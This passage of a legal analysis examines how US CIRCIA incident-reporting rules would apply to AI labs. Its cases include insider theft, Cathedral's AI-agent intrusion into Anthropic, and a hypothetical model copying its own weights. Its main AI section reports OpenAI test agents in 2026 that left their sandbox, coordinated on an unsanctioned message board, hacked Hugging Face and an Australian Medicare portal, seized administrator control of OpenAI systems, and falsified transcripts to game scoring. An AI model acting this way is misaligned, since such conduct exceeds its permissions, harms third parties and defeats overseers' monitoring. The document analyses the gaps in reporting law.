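| 29 December | Logs show hundreds of uploads, many with names matching the codenames of Google's AI chips | It has a reasonable belief, so the period starts |
| 1 January 2024 | | The first report is due |
| 5 January | Google refers the case to the FBI | The report is already four days late |

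The dates around the tip are slightly uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), summarising the indictment, says Google learned of the presentation three days after Ding resigned on 26 December, which would be 29 December. The deadline could also be a day or two later if investigators took longer to review the logs.

It is harder to say whether the reporting period had started by 8 December. Google knew by then that an employee, Ding, had put company files in a personal account, which was arguably already a reportable theft. But the investigators knew of only 66 files and suspected that Ding wanted to recruit colleagues. A company that mistakes a substantial loss for a small personnel problem does not yet believe that the loss has occurred. Congress did not start the period when a company *should* have known, although it could have.

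That choice favours companies with poor monitoring, since a lab that never checks its logs may never form the belief. CISA expects companies to investigate warning signs quickly, but the statute does not require them to look for theft. Theft is also difficult to detect. Google's tracking software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to The Wire China, and the company failed to connect the badge swipes an intern was making for Ding in California with a laptop in China.

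According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement on 8 December.

In insider cases, it may also be unclear whose belief that an incident has occurred starts the reporting period. CISA assumed that technical staff would usually be the first to recognise an incident. But a manager, a lawyer or someone in human resources may be the one who gets a tip about an insider, and they may not think of it as a cyber incident. A lab that wanted to meet the deadline would need to tell those departments when to call the security team.

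Google would then have had to send supplemental reports as it learned more. Prosecutors' count of stolen files roughly doubled between the two indictments, and a change of that size would surely make an early report materially incomplete.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The second case involved less access and is less likely to lead to a report. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes the allegations. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room that the company's executives use. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a television's USB port about two days earlier. Prosecutors say that security cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates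 and that he had no authority to enter it. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. A recording of such a meeting could be as valuable to a competitor as a folder of documents. Lawful authority is also a much simpler question here than in Ding's case, because OpenAI gave nobody permission to secretly record its executives.

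CIRCIA is hard to apply to secrets shared in conversation because it protects information systems and the information on them. Federal law defines an information system as a set of information resources organised to collect, process, store or share information. Spoken words are not on such a system. Under the same law, information resources can include personnel, so a lawyer might argue that a meeting of executives is an information system, but that reading would also cover any two employees talking.

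A better argument is that the executives were discussing information that OpenAI also kept on its servers, so the recorder jeopardised the confidentiality of information on a system. Read very literally, the definition of a cyber incident might cover this. The incident still would not be reportable, because the first of the four reportable impacts is a substantial loss of confidentiality of an information system or network, and a recorder that only captures sound does not affect the confidentiality of the servers. CISA cannot lower this threshold in the final rule, since Congress set it as a minimum.

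The recorder's connection to the television's USB port is irrelevant if it supplied only power, but the recorder would have compromised a system in the ordinary sense if it copied data from the television or joined OpenAI's network. Kanchwala reports that the complaint cites chatbot prompts about "live listening" and about the device's MAC address, which identifies hardware on a network. Those prompts suggest that the recorder could connect to something, but the published allegations do not include a connection to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would have had to find out what the recorder did before it could tell whether the incident was reportable, and the recorder's contents were encrypted.

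Several other kinds of insider behaviour fall on one side or the other of the same two tests.

| What the employee does | Cyber incident? | Reportable under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a frontier model's weights to a personal drive for a rival | Probably | Probably; the loss is clearly substantial |
| Takes a few confidential files home to finish some work | Arguable | Probably not, because the loss is small and the purpose innocent |
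| Photographs a secret document on a work screen | Probably | Depends on how much the photographs reveal |
| Joins a rival and uses a training method from memory | No | No |
| Records a private meeting with a device that touches no computer | Probably not | No |

When a Chinese business partner asked Ding about confidentiality, he replied that once a person had left a job, the rules covered documents but not knowledge. Trade secret law is stricter than that, but his description is roughly right for CIRCIA.

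### Why a company might prefer silence

A company can often keep an insider theft secret. Customers see no outage, nobody posts a ransom note, and the thief has good reason to say nothing. There may also be no press coverage to prompt questions from CISA.

Publicity about theft by an employee is also embarrassing. A lab can say that almost nobody could have stopped a foreign intelligence service from breaking in, but it has no such excuse when an employee uploads files for a year. At Ding's trial, Google's security staff had to explain publicly why they had missed him, and a former defence official told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". A lab that wants to sue a former employee must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep its secrets, and a public account of how easily they were taken could help the employee's case.

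CIRCIA's confidentiality rules address much of this, but they do less about the risk of accusing the wrong person. A report must include identifying information about anyone the company reasonably believes is responsible, so a lab might have to name one of its own engineers to the government within 72 hours, before it has heard the engineer's side. CISA's proposed procedures for protecting personal information in reports, and its draft guidance for other agencies that receive them, would limit what officials do with the name but would not help the lab identify the right person in time.

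Some companies do report incidents. OpenAI reported the recorder to the FBI and fired the engineer, according to Lacsina in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Reporting to the FBI can help a company that wants an arrest, but it does not warn other labs.

### What CISA could do with the report

Insider reports would contain few of the technical clues that CISA usually shares, such as malicious software or the addresses of hackers' servers. They would be useful for showing how employees took secrets and how outsiders approached them. A warning that someone had defeated leak detection by pasting documents into a notes app would have helped any lab with similar software. If engineers at three labs had dealt with the same recruiter before copying files, only an agency with all three reports could see the connection. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head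 of cybersecurity, said in remarks quoted by Mascellino that what one organization detects can protect another.

The speed of reporting can also matter. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his house on the 6th, a day after Google's referral. If a CIRCIA report had been due on 1 January, CISA would have had to share it with other agencies by the 2nd. If those agencies had included the FBI, it would have learned of the case about three days earlier. No law prevented Google from alerting the FBI even sooner, by telephoning on 29 December.

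CISA already asks about insiders on its November 2026 voluntary form. This is weak evidence of how CISA interprets "without lawful authority", because it may not use the form for CIRCIA reports. But the question lets CISA start counting insider cases now, at least among companies that choose to report them.

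## Breaches through suppliers and uninvited security research

Under the 2024 proposal, a covered lab would have to report almost any intrusion that came through a compromised supplier, even if the intruders took nothing important. Intrusions the lab had invited, such as commissioned security tests, would be exempt. In 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Whether Anthropic would have had to report this under the proposal depends largely on whether Cathedral stayed within the terms of Anthropic's invitation.

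### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders include former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The company ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find and report security flaws. Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

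*The Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, reports that the agents reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed part of this, acknowledging limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said those systems held some business contacts and basic user account records, and that Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success before turning to the suppliers' tools.

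Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off the access the same day. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. It switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and told federal officials.

The two companies disagree more about what the intrusion meant than about what happened. Cathedral called it a wake-up call because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the country's most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but added that many companies struggle with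 outside software connected to their systems.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bug bounty rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, 凤凰网 reports.

### When access through a supplier is enough

The other three impacts that make an incident reportable depend on how much harm it does. The fourth, the third-party prong, depends on how the intruder got in. Under § 226.1 of CISA's draft regulation, a covered entity would have to report unauthorised access to its systems, or to nonpublic information on them, if the access came through either of two routes:

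- a compromised cloud service provider, managed service provider or other company that hosts data
- a supply chain compromise, meaning a cyber incident somewhere in the chain of hardware and software behind a system that an attacker can use against that system

CISA's examples of the second route include hijacked software updates and tampered open-source code.

The draft does not require the access to be substantial. One of CISA's examples of a reportable incident is a tampered update that lets someone into a company's business systems, even if there is no sign that they took any data.

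CISA left out the word on purpose, arguing that an attack through a shared supplier can harm the whole country even when each victim suffers little. Besides SolarWinds, it pointed to the 2021 attack on Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage their clients' computers. A company that sees only a minor intrusion on its own network cannot tell whether it is the only victim or one of thousands, but CISA might be able to if all the victims report.

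However, the rule would also cover trivial events. If someone used a supplier's stolen password to open a lab's list of office holidays, the lab would have to report it within 72 hours. It would not have to report the same access through a flaw in its own code, because CISA says such flaws fall outside the third-party prong. Speakers at the June 2026 town halls feared that companies would send CISA too many reports of little value, and for this prong their concern is reasonable.

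CISA is also not entirely consistent. Congress did not attach "substantial" or a similar word to business disruption either, but CISA said it would read some level of significance into that impact because the whole list defines a *substantial* cyber incident. That reasoning would seem to apply to access through a supplier too.

A company could also challenge the prong in court based on the wording of the statute. 6 U.S.C. § 681b(c)(2)(A)(iii) refers to "unauthorized access or disruption of business or industrial operations due to loss of service" through a compromised supplier. If "due to loss of service" applies to both the access and the disruption, access without an outage is not enough, and CISA has gone below the minimum that Congress set. But losing a service rarely gives anyone unauthorised access, so the words make much better sense if they apply only to the disruption. CISA reads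 them that way, and a court probably would too.

CISA could add "substantial" to the third-party prong in the final rule, since it may set a higher threshold than Congress did. In 2024 it asked for comments on adding such a word to the business disruption impact, but did not specifically ask about adding one to the third-party prong. Alternatively, CISA could keep the prong broad and exempt access that exposes nothing sensitive.

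### Whether Cathedral came in through a compromised supplier

Whether Anthropic would have had to report the Cathedral intrusion would depend largely on the third-party prong, leaving aside for now whether Anthropic had invited it. The intrusion would be hard to fit under the other three impacts. The access was brief, and CISA treats the short-term loss of a business system as minor. Anthropic might have had to report a substantial loss of confidentiality if the Slack messages revealed valuable research, but the published descriptions are too general to show whether they did.

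Breaking in through another company's software does not automatically meet the requirement. CISA says that exploiting a vulnerability in a cloud service supplied to a covered entity would qualify. If the sales and administration tools ran on the supplier's servers, as many such products do, the intrusion fits that example well.

The answer is less clear if Anthropic ran the software on its own machines. A flaw in a product is not itself a cyber incident in the supply chain, and CISA's examples mostly involve someone tampering with a product before it reaches the customer. Almost every intrusion exploits a flaw in software the victim bought, so if all of these counted, the prong would cover nearly every intrusion.

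The fault might also have been partly Anthropic's. CISA says the third-party prong does not cover access that results from a gap in a company's own access controls. Stamos's criticism of how Anthropic managed its suppliers is weak evidence of such a gap, while the supplier's fix suggests at least some of the fault was in the product. Anthropic would not have needed to settle this before reporting, because a reasonable belief that a supplier was the cause is enough.

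#### Mercor and Claude Mythos

In another case, the supplier was Mercor, which recruits workers to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group used information from a breach of Mercor to help it find and use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Mercor had itself been a victim of a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

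If Mercor were a covered entity, it would have to report its own breach, which involved unauthorised access through a compromised open-source tool.

It is arguable whether Anthropic would have to report. The group plainly lacked permission to use Mythos, and the draft covers access "facilitated through" a supply chain compromise, which could include access that stolen information made easier. But CISA describes a system's supply chain as the layers of hardware and software that make it work, and a recruitment company is neither. NIST's definition, which CISA also cites, is wider and includes sourcing services. Under that definition, Anthropic would probably have to report even if the group only asked the model a few questions.

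### Whether Anthropic had invited Cathedral

CIRCIA excludes an incident that someone causes in good faith and "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the information system. A lab therefore cannot use the exclusion if a researcher breaks in uninvited, even if the researcher acted in good faith. Congress wrote the exclusion into the statute, so CISA must keep it in the final rule.

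The exclusion clearly covers a security firm that a lab hires to test its defences. It also covers a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a device while doing what the customer asked. A bug bounty programme is less obviously a "specific request", because the company invites the public to take part and may not know who has accepted.

CISA would still exempt incidents caused by bug bounty research from reporting, as long as the lab authorised the research beforehand. This interpretation appears in CISA's explanation of the proposal and not in the draft regulation, so a judge might not accept it. It seems reasonable, though, because a programme that names the systems to test and the methods to use makes a fairly specific request.

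Anthropic's programme existed before Cathedral's agents got in, so the timing is not a problem. The harder issue is whose system they entered. The request must come from the system's owner or operator, so a lab can invite people to attack its own systems but not its supplier's. If the software ran on the supplier's servers, Cathedral may have needed the supplier's permission as well as Anthropic's. Hosting on the supplier's servers would therefore bring the intrusion most clearly under the third-party prong, but it would also make the exclusion harder to use.

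Cathedral's conduct matters too. CISA expects good-faith researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, so it expects authorised research to cause a reportable incident only rarely. CISA's template policy for federal civilian agencies bars researchers from copying data or using a flaw to move into other systems. Reading salary details and internal messages seems to go beyond showing that a flaw exists. Cathedral could answer that it had to open a few records to show how far an attacker could get.

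Anthropic's two complaints would affect the exclusion differently. If Cathedral went beyond what the programme allowed, it was no longer acting in response to Anthropic's request, and the exclusion would not cover that part of its work. If it stayed within those limits but gave an incomplete account afterwards, the intrusion would still be a response to the request, and the omission would only be evidence about whether Cathedral acted in good faith. Breaking a minor rule, such as using the wrong form, should make no difference.

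| If the facts were that | Does the good-faith exclusion apply? | Would Anthropic have to report under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| The programme validly covered the software, and Cathedral kept to its rules | Yes | No |
| The programme covered only Anthropic's own software | Probably not | Probably, under the third-party prong |
| The programme covered the software, but Cathedral opened more data than the rules allowed | Not for the extra access | Probably, if the access came through a compromised supplier |
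| Cathedral kept to the rules but did not disclose everything it had done | Arguable | Arguable |

This gives labs an incentive to excuse researchers who break their rules. By saying publicly that Cathedral broke the rules, Anthropic strengthens the case that it would have had to report the intrusion. It would have had a better argument for not reporting if it had praised Cathedral's work. A lab that wanted to avoid reports could write broad bug bounty rules and forgive researchers who stretched them, although broad rules would also invite more people into its systems.

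The 72-hour limit leaves less room for this. When monitoring software flags an intruder, the lab usually cannot tell a researcher from a spy. CISA says a company must report an otherwise reportable incident if it reasonably believes the intruder *may* have acted without lawful authority. The company need not report if it confirms before the deadline that it had authorised the work. If a researcher waits a week to get in touch, the lab could therefore have to report an intrusion it had invited.

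Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral, although CIRCIA did not require it to. A mandatory report would have had a deadline and a standard set of details. These requirements might have most helped other companies that used the same software, because CISA could have warned them without naming Anthropic.

### Weights on a cloud provider's servers

Labs rent much of their computing power, so a model's weights may sit in a data centre owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Intruders could copy the weights by breaching the provider.

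A covered lab would have to report the theft, because it is a substantial loss of confidentiality however the intruders got in. It also meets the third-party prong, because the access came through a compromised cloud provider. The lab might object that the draft requires the affected "information system" to be its own, and that the servers were not. But CISA clearly expects cloud customers to report, and says that if a breach at one provider seriously affects several unrelated covered customers, each must file.

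The provider's duty to report is separate from the customer's. CISA says a provider does not have to report merely because an incident harmed a customer, even if the provider's own security failed. It must report only if it is a covered entity, as the large cloud companies would be, and suffers a reportable impact itself. An intrusion that took over its administrative systems would cause such an impact. A breach that directly harms only customers could also do so, if it affects them so badly that it substantially disrupts the provider's own business.

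| How the intruders get the weights | Covered lab | Covered cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| They take over the provider's administrative systems and copy many customers' files | Must report | Must report the harm to its own network |
| They exploit a flaw in one storage service and reach only the lab's files | Must report | Probably does not have to report |
| They use a lab engineer's stolen password, and the provider's systems work as designed | Must report, because the loss is substantial | Does not have to report |

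The second row is the least certain. The stolen files were on the provider's servers, so on a literal reading the provider's system also lost confidentiality. Under that reading, providers would have to report almost every serious theft from a customer, which CISA says it does not intend.

If the lab is not a covered entity, it is possible that neither the lab nor its provider would have to report. A small research lab could lose its only model through a flaw that did the provider little harm, and CISA would hear about it only if either volunteered the information. CISA probably could not close this gap by requiring providers to report on their customers' behalf, because Congress limited the duty to incidents that a covered entity itself "experiences".

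#### Who finds out first

The provider will often discover the theft before the lab does. CIRCIA does not require the provider to tell its customers, and the lab's 72 hours start only when the lab itself reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If the provider investigates for three weeks before telling the lab, the lab could report more than three weeks after the theft and still be on time. A lab can shorten that delay by writing a notification deadline into its contract with the provider, which it would want for its own protection anyway.

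The lab could also authorise the provider to file on its behalf. This would make sense after a large breach, when the provider knows how the intruders got in and dozens of customers would otherwise send CISA incomplete reports of the same incident. If the lab and the cloud business belong to the same group, as at Google, they could file a single report covering both.

The good-faith exclusion can also apply to a test that the affected lab never agreed to. If a cloud provider commissions a test of its own systems and the testers accidentally cause an incident for its customers, CISA says that neither the provider nor the customers have to report it, because the provider owns the system and asked for the test. Such a test could therefore expose a lab's weights, and CISA might not hear of it.

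#### When the lab is the supplier

AI labs are also suppliers. Thousands of companies send confidential documents to models that run on a lab's servers, and many install its coding tools on their own machines. If intruders broke into a lab and read customers' stored conversations, each covered customer whose nonpublic information they accessed would have to report under the third-party prong. The lab would have to report the harm to its own systems but not to its customers.

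A tampered update to a popular coding agent would produce far more reports. Every covered company where the update gave intruders access would have to file within 72 hours of reasonably believing this had happened, even if it lost no data. Most of the reports would describe minor intrusions, but CISA could use them together to see how far the attack had spread, which is why it left "substantial" out of the prong.

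## AI agents that break into other systems

CIRCIA would not require an AI lab to report that one of its agents had broken into someone else's computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and using other software. Congress placed the reporting duty on the organisation that suffers an incident, and CISA cannot change that in the final rule. A covered lab would probably have to report an agent that took over the lab's own systems. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's computers and also took over OpenAI's own systems.

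### What the agents reached in July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, models try to exploit flaws in target software, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

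According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read Hugging Face users' private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

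METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Two staff from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI (2026) had first said they were after the solutions.

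| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents take administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI's incident responders, on 5 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it | The public; law enforcement had heard by then |
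| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI, through a monitoring alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public |

OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

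### Who would report the Hugging Face break-in

Section 681b(a)(1) of the U.S. Code requires a report from a covered entity "that experiences a covered cyber incident". The definition of a covered cyber incident also uses the verb "experience", and one of the exceptions refers to the reporting company as "the victim". The duty to report ransom payments also concerns an attack "against the covered entity". CISA's 2024 proposal followed this structure, making an incident reportable only if it harms the covered entity itself.

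Hugging Face would have had to report the intrusion if it were a covered entity, which is arguable under the proposal. The intruders had production credentials and private source code, so they surely caused a substantial loss of confidentiality. Hugging Face detected them in the week of Monday 13 July, so its report would have been due between 16 and 19 July.

That report could have described the attack but not identified the attacker, because on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was driving the agents. Hugging Face could have named OpenAI only in a supplement, after OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. CISA would then have learned of OpenAI's role from Hugging Face, and only because OpenAI had chosen to tell the company.

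CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI itself to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, regardless of OpenAI's intent. Even a criminal who attacked Hugging Face on purpose would have had no duty to report under CIRCIA. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

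A covered developer could have to report as the victim of its own agents. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and on 17 July it asked whether the breach had affected its data. If the intruders had opened OpenAI's private files there, and CIRCIA had covered OpenAI, the company would probably have had to report under the third-party prong, because Hugging Face hosted its data. It could have filed that report before it knew that the intruders were its own agents.

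### The takeover of OpenAI's research systems

The event of 19 July differs because OpenAI was the victim. Agents in one test gained full control of the machine they were running on and moved into connected systems. In a separate test, agents using another unreleased model took control of a group of cloud servers and obtained login tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage access to its cloud. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

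OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not investigate it, so the public account comes from OpenAI. Whether it would have been reportable depends on three points.

#### Whether a company's own software can lack lawful authority

A cyber incident is an "occurrence", which does not need a human culprit, so an AI agent can cause one. It is less obvious that OpenAI's software can lack lawful authority on OpenAI's own machines.

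A lab could argue that an AI agent running on the lab's own computers cannot act without lawful authority. It could say that a company may do what it likes with its own computers, and that OpenAI's staff started the test that led to everything the agents did. If a faulty script deletes a company's database, people call it a bug, and few would say the script acted without lawful authority. On this view, the takeover was also a malfunction.

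The better argument is that software has only the authority its owner gives it. Ransomware, for example, gains no authority by running on its victim's servers. OpenAI let the agents use particular tools inside a closed test, but they obtained administrator rights that nobody had approved. OpenAI itself describes the episode discovered on 5 July in the language of a break-in, calling it an "administrator-level compromise" and mentioning an "unauthorized" user account.

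Like Linwei Ding at Google, the agents had permission to use the system but not to do what they did there. The comparison is imperfect, because trade secret law forbade Ding's uploads, while no law specifies what an agent may do. A judge would have to rely on the lab's own rules for the test, which may be vague or unwritten. CISA could help by stating in the final rule that an agent acts without lawful authority when it exceeds the permissions its operator gave it.

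#### Whether the loss was substantial

The takeover was probably a substantial incident, though a theft of weights would be a clearer case. CISA says that even brief access to privileged credentials can be a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the agents obtained credentials for some of the most sensitive services in the research environment.

The damage to integrity is easier to show. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected servers from scratch, which companies do when they can no longer trust their machines.

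On the other hand, OpenAI says the July events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. Its staff began removing the agents' access within hours of the alert. OpenAI has not said that any outsider obtained the tokens, and they are arguably still secret if only the company's own software has read them. NIST's definition of confidentiality supports the opposite view, because it covers restrictions on access as well as on disclosure.

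If CISA limits the final rule to critical systems, the event would probably not be reportable, because it happened on research computers that serve no customers.

#### Whether the test was a request

The good-faith exclusion requires a specific request from the system's owner or operator. OpenAI owned the systems, and it says the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which sounds like a request. The exclusion can also cover a contractor's accidents.

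But OpenAI asked the agents to attack the test's targets, not the computers running the test, and it calls their actions unintended. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their tasks, and the takeover of OpenAI's servers seems no closer to what anyone had requested. A contractor who makes a mistake while doing the job is in a better position than one who leaves the job to do something else.

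The exclusion is also hard to apply to agents because it covers incidents perpetrated by "an entity", and an agent is not a person or an organisation. A lab would have to say that its testing team was the entity and that the lab had made a request to itself. Congress more likely had two parties in mind, a customer and a tester.

The exclusion therefore probably does not cover the takeover. A lab that asks its agents to try to escape, to test its own defences, would have a much better claim to the exclusion. It could never cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because only Hugging Face could have made the request it requires.

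#### When the 72 hours would have started

A report would have been due on 22 July, counting from the alert on 19 July, or on 23 July, counting from the discoveries of the next day. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, before either deadline. It said that its models had moved through its research environment, but it did not separately describe the 19 July takeover until later, at the Black Hat security conference and in its technical report.

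An earlier event might have required a report. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders shut down the internal service after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it. If that was a reportable incident, the report was due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

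A report to CISA would not by itself have prevented the attack, but preparing one would have required someone to work out what the agents had been doing and whether it was serious. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications at the time. The company fixed what it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents may also have tampered with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the test's scoring system, not investigators, but a lab that relied on such transcripts could still give CISA a wrong account and have to correct it later.

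### The Australian Medicare portal

Nobody would have had to report an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website to CISA. On 19 June 2026 the agent, which was researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

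OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. The email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

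Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Australia was responsible for those delays, but the agency had already gone 83 days without a warning, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. By 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was publicly complaining that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

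The victim, Services Australia, is a foreign government agency and not a covered entity under any plausible reading of CIRCIA. OpenAI has not described any harm to its own systems. If the AI agent had hacked the American Medicare programme, existing rules would have required the federal agency in charge to report the incident to CISA, but only once the agency noticed it.

The statute defines a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to harm, among other things, US foreign relations. A US company's agent hacking an ally's health system could plausibly qualify. But CISA uses that category to choose which reported incidents to review, and it does not create a separate duty to report.

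### A model that copies its own weights

Suppose an agent at a covered lab, while working on another task, finds a way to access its own weights and copies them to a rented server outside the lab's control.

Only victims have to report, and here the lab is the victim. An agent that copies the lab's weights to a stranger's server breaks the restrictions on who may hold the lab's most sensitive data. Under the 2024 proposal the lab would probably have to report this, for much the same reasons as a theft by hackers. It is again uncertain whether the agent had lawful authority, though the lab's argument that it did is weaker than it was for the July takeover. A company might tolerate some strange behaviour on its test machines, but no lab that keeps its weights secret would let an agent send them there.

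CISA's definition of a reportable incident applies regardless of cause. Its example of data theft, which involves "intentional exfiltration" for an "unauthorized purpose", only illustrates that definition. A lab might argue that software has no intentions or purposes, but CISA does not need to settle that question to apply the definition.

The lab could also say that nobody has read the weights. If only the agent could open the account it used, the secret might not have reached any person. But the lab could not count on that, because the server's owner, or anyone who broke into the server, might be able to copy the files.

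The lab would also have to send CISA updates for longer than after most thefts, because it could hardly say the incident was fully resolved while a copy of the model was still running somewhere and might be taking further action.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer.

| What the agent does | Who experiences the incident | Would a covered lab have to report under the 2024 proposal? |
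|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server outside the lab's control | The lab | Probably |
| Copies them to another of the lab's own servers without permission | The lab | Probably not, unless it gained privileged access on the way |
| Tries to copy them, but the lab blocks the transfer | The lab, if the agent got into a protected system | Depends on how much access it gained |
| Uses a copy running elsewhere to attack a hospital | The hospital | Only the loss of the weights, not the attack |
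| Deletes a customer's files while working for that customer | The customer | No, though a covered customer might have to |

The third row would most interest people who worry about labs losing control of their models. An agent's failed attempt to copy itself past the lab's defences is a warning about every similar model, but CIRCIA treats it like any other blocked intrusion.

### How serious the gap is

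The case for calling this CIRCIA's main gap for AI is that the developer may be the only one who knows about a break-in. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of its portal. OpenAI found it by searching its own records, which no victim could have searched. A victim also sees only its own part of an attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and had entered a few more accounts during other tests. The owners of those accounts may not be covered entities, and some may never have suspected a break-in.

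Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of discovering it. But according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, a large group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

The reply is that Congress wrote CIRCIA to help victims and warn others about attackers, not to expose a developer's failures of control. The text supports this. Congress told CISA to use the reports to study the tactics that "adversaries" use, and the reporting duty does not require companies to account for harm they have done to others. The omission is not specific to AI. A software company whose faulty product lets thieves into a thousand customers' networks does not have to report those break-ins under CIRCIA unless the company is also a victim.

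CIRCIA's protections also suit victims much better than developers whose agents cause incidents. The law limits what regulators can do with a company's report, which is fair in return for reporting when the company is the victim. If Congress simply extended the duty to companies that *cause* incidents, a lab could report that its agents had hacked a hospital, and regulators would then be limited in how they could use that report. Regulators could still act on what the hospital told them, but the hospital might know very little.

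The reply is stronger as an explanation of the gap than as evidence that the gap is harmless. A developer's duty to report would add more when the developer notices an intrusion before the victim does. It would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face found the attack, told law enforcement and warned the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It would have added a lot in the Medicare case, where a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The duty would be most useful for intrusions that are hard to detect at organisations with weak monitoring, and these will probably become more common as agents get better at hacking.

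CISA can do little in the final rule to make labs report their agents' break-ins, because the statute requires reports only from covered entities that "experience" an incident. CISA could add a question to its reporting form about whether an AI agent caused the incident and, if known, who was running it. Victims' answers would help it connect attacks from the same lab. CISA could also encourage labs to report break-ins voluntarily.

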